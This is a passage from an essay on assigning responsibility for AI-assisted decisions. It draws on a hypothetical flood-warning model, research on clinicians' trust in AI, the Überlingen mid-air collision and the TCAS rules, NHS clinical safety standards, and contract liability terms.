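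An automatic log doesn't need anyone to volunteer a report, but parts of it still depend on staff being honest. The officer chooses what reason to enter. If she fears punishment, "no reports to the contrary" is safer to enter than "too busy to check", even if she was too busy and the agency would learn from that entry that it needs more staff. She could also make her real decision by phone and enter it in the log afterwards.

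Staff may resist record-keeping even when it comes with safeguards. Some hospitals have installed recorders that capture video, sound and patient data in operating rooms. The developers blur faces, alter voices and delete the recordings within 30 days, but *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2024 that some staff had turned the devices around or unplugged them. Such reports suggest that safeguards reassure staff only if staff trust them, though they don't show how common resistance is.

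The agency will also find it harder to promise protection for a recommendation log than for flight data, because the log has to identify the officer. It can promise not to discipline officers for honest mistakes, but a court could still order it to hand over the log.

### Is more trust the right goal?

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) measured how trust relates to mistakes. Doctors each diagnosed 30 patient cases with advice from a simulated AI that was right about 71% of the time. For each case, they gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's, made a final decision, learned the correct answer and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

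The researchers looked at cases in which the doctor had first disagreed with the AI. Doctors with high trust switched to the AI's diagnosis in 26% of the cases where it was wrong, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected the AI's diagnosis in 68% of the cases where it was right, compared with 40% otherwise. The researchers didn't assign trust levels, so other differences between the doctors may explain part of these gaps, and each group had only about 20 doctors. But the pattern suggests that raising everyone's trust would help doctors who trust the AI too little and harm those who trust it too much.

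Srinivasan and Thomason then varied the AI's explanations according to the user's trust. When trust was low, users saw reasons for the AI's answer, and when trust was high, they saw reasons it might be wrong. Both changes reduced mistakes and generally worked better than giving the same explanation every time. In a separate test with science questions, a ten-second pause before the final decision also helped users with high trust.

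A city could use its log in a similar way. If an officer had accepted every recommendation for six months, her screen could flag old readings more prominently. However, the researchers could not reliably infer people's trust from their behaviour, and an officer who accepts every recommendation may still have checked each one.

Staff can believe that the flood model is usually right, and they can separately believe that their agency will treat them fairly if the model is wrong. A log gives them no new reason for the first belief unless someone uses it to check the model, but it can be a good reason for the second if the agency has sensible rules. A single question about trust doesn't separate the two, so an agency could mistake relief about blame for confidence in the model and conclude that its officers need less support at night.

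### An experiment that would isolate logging

The missing experiment would change only the log and include recommendations that are wrong. Suppose emergency staff from several cities each take part in a simulated flood night, and researchers randomly assign them to one of four groups:

| Group | What the agency does with the record | What the group adds to the one above |
|---|---|---|
| No record | Keeps nothing | – |
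| Private record | Lets the officer, and nobody else, reopen her entries | Being able to check later |
| Reviewed record | Has a manager read some entries and ask her to justify them | Expecting to be judged |
| Protected record | Holds the same review, but with a written rule that honest mistakes bring no penalty and that she may use the record in her defence | Being protected |

Half of each group would also see a provenance panel with the gauge readings, the time since each last changed and the model version. Comparing people with and without the panel would separate the effect of seeing provenance from the effect of storing it. The researchers would have to record everyone's answers, even in the group with no record, so participants would need to believe that their agency could not see those answers.

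Each participant could handle 80 recommendations in an hour, at 45 seconds each. Eight would be wrong, four advising people to stay before a flood and four advising a needless evacuation. Participants would have radio reports and the river curve, so they could catch most of the errors without the panel. For two of the wrong recommendations, the panel should look normal, to test whether it gives false reassurance. Gao and colleagues propose a similar mix of correct and flawed recommendations for code review.

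The researchers would ask separately about trust in the model and about expected treatment by the agency. Reliance would be the share of recommendations that a participant accepts. For error detection, they could take the share of wrong recommendations she rejects and subtract the share of correct ones she rejects, so that nobody scores well by rejecting everything. Two invented results show why all these measures are necessary:

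| | No record | A log that reassures | A log that makes people check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1–5) | 3.4 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Recommendations accepted | 72 of 80 (90%) | 76 of 80 (95%) | 70 of 80 (88%) |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 4 of 72 | 2 of 72 | 4 of 72 |
| Error detection | 44 points | 22 points | 69 points |

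The reassuring log raises the trust rating by a full point, as Climate RADAR did, but it halves error detection. Someone choosing a log by a trust survey alone would therefore favour it. Counting right decisions wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the count is 72 out of 80 both with this log and with no record.

The experiment would need more people than one city employs. Suppose error-detection scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference between two groups. That difference is 0.6 standard deviations, so each group needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.6² ≈ 44 people, or 176 across all four groups. Correcting for multiple comparisons would raise that number. If the true difference is only half as large, each group needs about four times as many people.

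A single evening also can't show what happens once staff get used to the log. They may forget about it within weeks, or start to fear it after a colleague gets into trouble. Lim likewise measured only short-term trust and plans longer studies. A follow-up could introduce the log in different cities at different times, in random order, and test officers every few months with a simulated frozen gauge. Researchers would also need a confidential record of decisions in the cities still waiting for the log, so the study would compare a log that managers can read with one that they can't.

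## How can responsibility be assigned before anything goes wrong?

Seventy-one people died before aviation regulators made clear whether a pilot must follow a person or a machine when the two give conflicting advice.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo jet with two pilots were flying at the same height on crossing paths near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of the ground. If two aircraft come too close, TCAS issues a "resolution advisory", an instruction to the crew to climb or descend. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau BFU, reconstructs the last minute before the collision.

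Forty-three seconds before the collision, an air traffic controller in Zurich told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS told them to climb and told the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the "climb" instruction, but the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. Both aircraft descended. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 13 seconds before the collision, but another aircraft was calling at the same time and the controller didn't notice the message.

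The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller's instruction and the other followed its TCAS advisory. The investigators concluded that the instruction, though late, would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The advisories would presumably have worked too if both crews had followed them.

The rules gave the Tupolev's crew little help. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, allowed pilots to deviate from right of way because of an advisory but didn't clearly require them to follow it. The aircraft's operations manual gave the controller priority. A 1997 ICAO letter was much clearer, but it partly contradicted ICAO's own rules.

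The UK CAA's current rule, *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow an advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once an aircraft leaves its cleared path to follow an advisory, or a pilot reports one, the controller is no longer responsible for keeping it apart from any aircraft that the manoeuvre directly affects. The controller is responsible again after acknowledging that the aircraft is back on its clearance, or after giving a new clearance that the crew acknowledges.

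Responsibility can therefore end before the controller knows it. ICAO's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services* notes that controllers don't know about an advisory unless the pilot tells them. The Boeing's crew took 23 seconds to report theirs. The rule is fair, because a controller can't keep aircraft apart while their crews are following instructions she can't see. But it only assigns the task of keeping them apart, and a court could still ask why she had let them get so close. She also keeps some duties. In the United States, these include helping the deviating aircraft if its crew asks, according to FAA's *TTP Industry Alert Bulletin* (2022).

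### Why the rule works for TCAS

TCAS advises only on whether to climb or descend, and it usually has better data for this than the controller. The controllers' guide *ACAS* explains that TCAS altitude data are more accurate than radar and that the system reassesses each advisory every second. The systems on the two aircraft also coordinate their advice, so a pilot who disobeys makes the other crew's correct manoeuvre dangerous. The rule to follow TCAS applies from the advisory until the system reports that the aircraft are clear of each other. The exceptions are few and known in advance, such as the priority that ICAO's procedures give to warnings about a stall or the ground.

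The flood model has almost none of these features. It estimates a risk over several hours from gauges that may be wrong, and people outside the system may have information that the model doesn't use. No second model depends on the officer following the recommendation. The developer can change the model with an update, whereas regulators require crews around the world to respond to TCAS in the same way. Following a false TCAS advisory usually means a short, unnecessary climb or descent, but following a false "do not evacuate" can leave people in their homes during a flood. A general rule that the AI prevails would have required the officer to make the same mistake.

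The city could still adopt a narrower rule, under which any report of water in a district would suspend a recommendation to stay, pending a check of the river. The fire crew's message at 02:05 would then have suspended the recommendation, if the radio room had been required to pass it on. Some reports would turn out to be blocked drains, but an unnecessary check is much less serious than a missed flood. The officer would also not have to weigh a message from the street against a figure of 6%.

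### Named people in the English health service

Since 2009, standards in the English health service have required both the manufacturer of a health IT system and the organisation using it to nominate a clinical safety officer. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* says this person must be a senior clinician with a current professional registration and training in clinical risk. The officer oversees a log of possible hazards and the safety case for the system.

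It is less clear what the officer answers for. NHS England makes the officer responsible for the process, whereas the NHS service standard calls the officer "accountable for clinical safety", which sounds like responsibility for the result. A hospital should decide which of these it means before it appoints an officer. An officer who has checked that a hazard assessment exists can fairly answer for the assessment, but not for every scan that a radiologist reads with the system.

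Many organisations haven't done the assessments. For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025) sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations and received some data from 178. These reported 14,747 uses of digital technologies, including but not limited to AI. Among the uses with assurance data, only 17.3% had safety documents from both the manufacturer and the organisation using the technology, and 70.1% had no documented assurance. Some organisations may have assessed risks without keeping the documents, but an investigator would have trouble distinguishing them from organisations that did nothing.

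Lack of time is one likely reason. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* reports a follow-up analysis in which NHS trusts had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time safety officers on average. The average trust in the original study used 107 technologies. At 220 working days a year, the officers would have 2.7 days a year for each technology. The real figure is probably lower, because most officers have other duties, and eleven organisations had made the role part of a senior leader's job.

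NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that organisations currently have a legal duty only to "have regard to" the standards, although NHS England calls compliance mandatory. Future versions of the standards are likely to use newer powers that require compliance. Focus groups for the review wanted the standards to stay mandatory and identified the governance of AI as a gap.

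### American hospitals, European aviation and armed forces

In the United States, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* in 2025. It advises hospitals to designate one or more people with technical expertise to lead the use of AI, keep the board informed, and identify who monitors the tools. CHAI has since added playbooks. A summary by CHCANYS, an association of community health centres in New York, includes a table of roles and advises organisations to define who can escalate a problem or override a decision.

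The Joint Commission also launched a voluntary certificate in 2026. It assesses how a hospital governs AI but doesn't validate individual products (Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*), so a certified hospital can still use a model that misses brain bleeds. The first health network to earn the certificate announced it only in July (Hackensack Meridian Health's *HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI* (2026)).

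The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by its relationship with the user. At level 1, AI supports a person's decisions. At level 2, which the agency treats as human-AI teaming, it makes some decisions or takes some actions under human oversight. At level 3, it may operate with little or no human intervention. In a paper for aviation authorities, EASA (2026) writes that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests asking whether the person's role is realistic in abnormal conditions, and who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation. EASA leaves regulators to answer the second question case by case. Detailed rules are not yet finished. The agency proposed general specifications in November 2025, and a second proposal is to apply them to particular areas of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

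In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, insists that humans remain "the sole decision-making authority" with ultimate responsibility. Taken literally, this conflicts with the rule on TCAS, which leaves pilots very little choice when the system warns of a possible collision. It would be more defensible to say that a machine may take priority only in situations that people have defined and tested beforehand.

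Armed forces assign responsibility through command. The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires people who authorise, direct or operate autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. It is debatable whether the directive, which covers weapon systems, applies to software that only recommends targets. Under the Rome Statute, which the United States has not joined, a military commander is criminally responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps. That rule fits a commander who ignores reports of massacres much better than one who approves a target from an outdated file, because the staff who kept the file may have committed no crime.

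### What a contract can move

A contract can also assign responsibility in advance, usually by specifying who pays. In an indemnity, one party promises to cover another's losses. In a disclaimer, the seller denies having promised something, such as accuracy. A liability cap limits what the seller owes.

Suppose the city pays the flood model's developer €80,000 a year, and their contract caps the developer's liability to the city at one year's fees. A court orders the city to pay residents €3 million and finds the developer equally at fault. The city could recover €1.5 million from the developer without the cap, but only €80,000 with it, unless the law overrides the clause. If the city had also promised to indemnify the developer, it might have to reimburse what the developer paid to residents who sued the developer directly. These terms change who has a financial reason to prevent the next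 flood, but not who caused this one or who deserves blame for it.

Standard terms for language models go further by requiring the user to check the output. OpenAI's December 2024 terms for individual users outside Europe required them to evaluate output for accuracy, with human review as appropriate, before using or sharing it. The terms also prohibited using output about a person to make medical or other important decisions about that person. They capped OpenAI's liability at $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Businesses can negotiate other terms, but a doctor who pastes a patient's symptoms into a personal account has accepted terms like these.

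A clause that requires a professional to verify every output is reasonable if she can do it. In a storm with recommendations for 40 districts, a duty officer who spends ten minutes checking each one needs 6 hours and 40 minutes. The city would have agreed to a duty that she can't perform. The clause might still help the developer, whose lawyers could argue in court that the city had promised to catch errors.

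EASA has a test that can be applied to verification clauses, although it was written for software tools that aviation organisations use. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need formal qualification, which is an official check that it is fit for its task. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without such verification, the tool should be qualified. By the same reasoning, the developer can expect its model to be tested less only if the city can show that officers check the model's output, and a signed verification clause is not evidence that they do.

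Hospitals often have to do the checking that neither the vendor nor a regulator has done. IHI's *AI Governance* calls this a "flipped responsibility". Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool and whether they will validate it on local data, and to discuss during contract negotiations who will monitor it. They also recommend a channel for communicating model changes. A city could add contract terms giving it the right to refuse an update and the right to the developer's records after an accident. Such records would have helped the investigators of the frozen gauge.

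### A responsibility table for the flood

The city can now name an owner for each task that a recommendation depends on. This is fair only if the owner has the authority, information, time and competence to do the task. The table lists a plausible owner for each task and applies these four tests to the city as it was on the night of the flood.

| Task and owner | Authority | Information | Time | Competence |
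|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data quality: the agency's hydrologist | No, only the supplier can withdraw a gauge | No, she gets no alert when a reading stops changing | No, she works days | Yes |
| Model updates: the agency's systems manager | No, the developer installs them itself | No, he gets a list of changes but no test results | Yes | In part, he knows software but not rivers |
| Alert threshold: the head of the agency | Yes | No, she has never seen how many floods and false alarms to expect at 20% | Yes | Yes, with the hydrologist's advice |
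| Evacuation decision: the duty officer | In part, she must call the supervisor before an evacuation | No, the screen has no river curve or radio reports | No, she covers the whole city alone | In part, nobody has shown her how the model fails |
| Log review: the city's safety auditor | In part, he can recommend changes but not order them | Yes | No, he has time to read the log only after accidents | Yes |

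Only 7 of the 20 answers are a clear "yes", and none of them is in the duty officer's row. Without the tests, the table would have looked complete, with her as the owner of the decision that everyone discusses after a flood.

Some answers are easy to change. The hydrologist needs a contractual right to exclude a gauge, an automatic alert when a reading stays the same in heavy rain, and a deputy on call at night. The systems manager needs the right to refuse a new version until it has passed a test that includes a failed gauge, and the hydrologist should approve the test. The head of the agency could ask for a yearly table of missed floods and false alarms at several thresholds.

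The audit need not take much time. If ten officers each receive 200 recommendations a year and reject 5%, the log contains 100 rejections. At six minutes each, the auditor can read those and 100 randomly chosen acceptances in 20 hours a year, plus the time for any acceptance that preceded a flood. The auditor's recommendations should go to the city council as well as the agency, so that the agency has to explain in public why it rejected any of them.

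The officer's row is the most expensive to implement because she needs a second officer whenever heavy rain is forecast. If the city won't pay for one, the table should list who made that decision and limit the officer's responsibility to what one person could have checked. Otherwise, she carries the risk of the city's decision to save a salary.

People also need to know what is in a table of responsibilities. Before the Überlingen collision, the air navigation company had assigned an expert to support the controller during technical work, but the controller didn't know this and took him for another technician. The company's manual called for someone to tell neighbouring control centres when the main telephone system was off, but it didn't specify who, and nobody did. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes before the collision and could not get through to Zurich by phone.

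### One name or several?

RAND advises organisations to name in writing one person, rather than a committee, to answer for each AI system's performance and for anything that goes wrong. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued that every organisation that develops or integrates AI that could cause harm should have a chief AI officer.

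One objection to naming an owner in advance is that it gives the organisation a scapegoat. The owner may lack the budget to fix a fault and still lose her job over it, which would make her a moral crumple zone. Naming an owner can also discourage honesty. Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, told the same workshop that rewarding people for having no accidents can lead them not to report accidents. An owner whose bonus depends on a clean record has a similar reason to overlook a fault.

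The Überlingen collision shows how badly someone close to an accident can suffer. In 2004 a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed the air traffic controller. The controller had been working alone at two workstations, without a visual warning that would have alerted him two and a half minutes before the collision, and his managers had tolerated single staffing at night for years. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, investigators criticised the air navigation company, Skyguide, more widely than any other party. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide managers of negligent homicide.

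But the same night also shows what can happen when responsibility is spread out. Several people each had part of the information, but nobody had the job of putting it together. The departing supervisor thought the system manager was responsible for the details of the technical work, so he told the controllers about it only in general terms. Neither system manager explained which functions would be missing. Other staff in the control room assumed that whoever had planned the work had dealt with the safety risks.

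This second problem seems worse to me than the first for tasks that fall between departments or companies, such as checking river data, because a task without an owner may not get done. Scapegoating is a greater risk for the final decision, where naming an owner adds little because everyone can already see who made it. It therefore makes sense to name one owner for each task, as in the table, rather than one for the whole system. A committee can still discuss the alert threshold, which trades off lives against needless evacuations, but one person should sign the result and be able to explain it.

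The owner should have to explain what happened but should not be presumed guilty. The hydrologist might tell an inquiry that she had asked in March for an alert on frozen gauges and that the head of the agency had refused to pay for it. The table would then have led the inquiry to the person responsible within a day, even though it listed someone else first.

### How much difference does it make?

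There is almost no evidence on whether naming owners prevents harm. Oskrochi and colleagues counted documents and did not measure injuries, and the Joint Commission's certificate is too new to have results. Accountable students made fewer errors in experiments, but they expected to justify their own decisions and were not managers responsible for a data feed. Even the aviation rule is supported mainly by reasoning about coordinated advice and by accidents like Überlingen. Mid-air collisions between airliners are so rare that a few years without one would be weak evidence that the rule works.

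In the English data, some organisations had assured all their technologies and others none, but comparing their incident counts could be misleading. An organisation with an active safety officer probably records more incidents, including minor ones that others never notice, so its records could make it look more dangerous even if its patients are safer.
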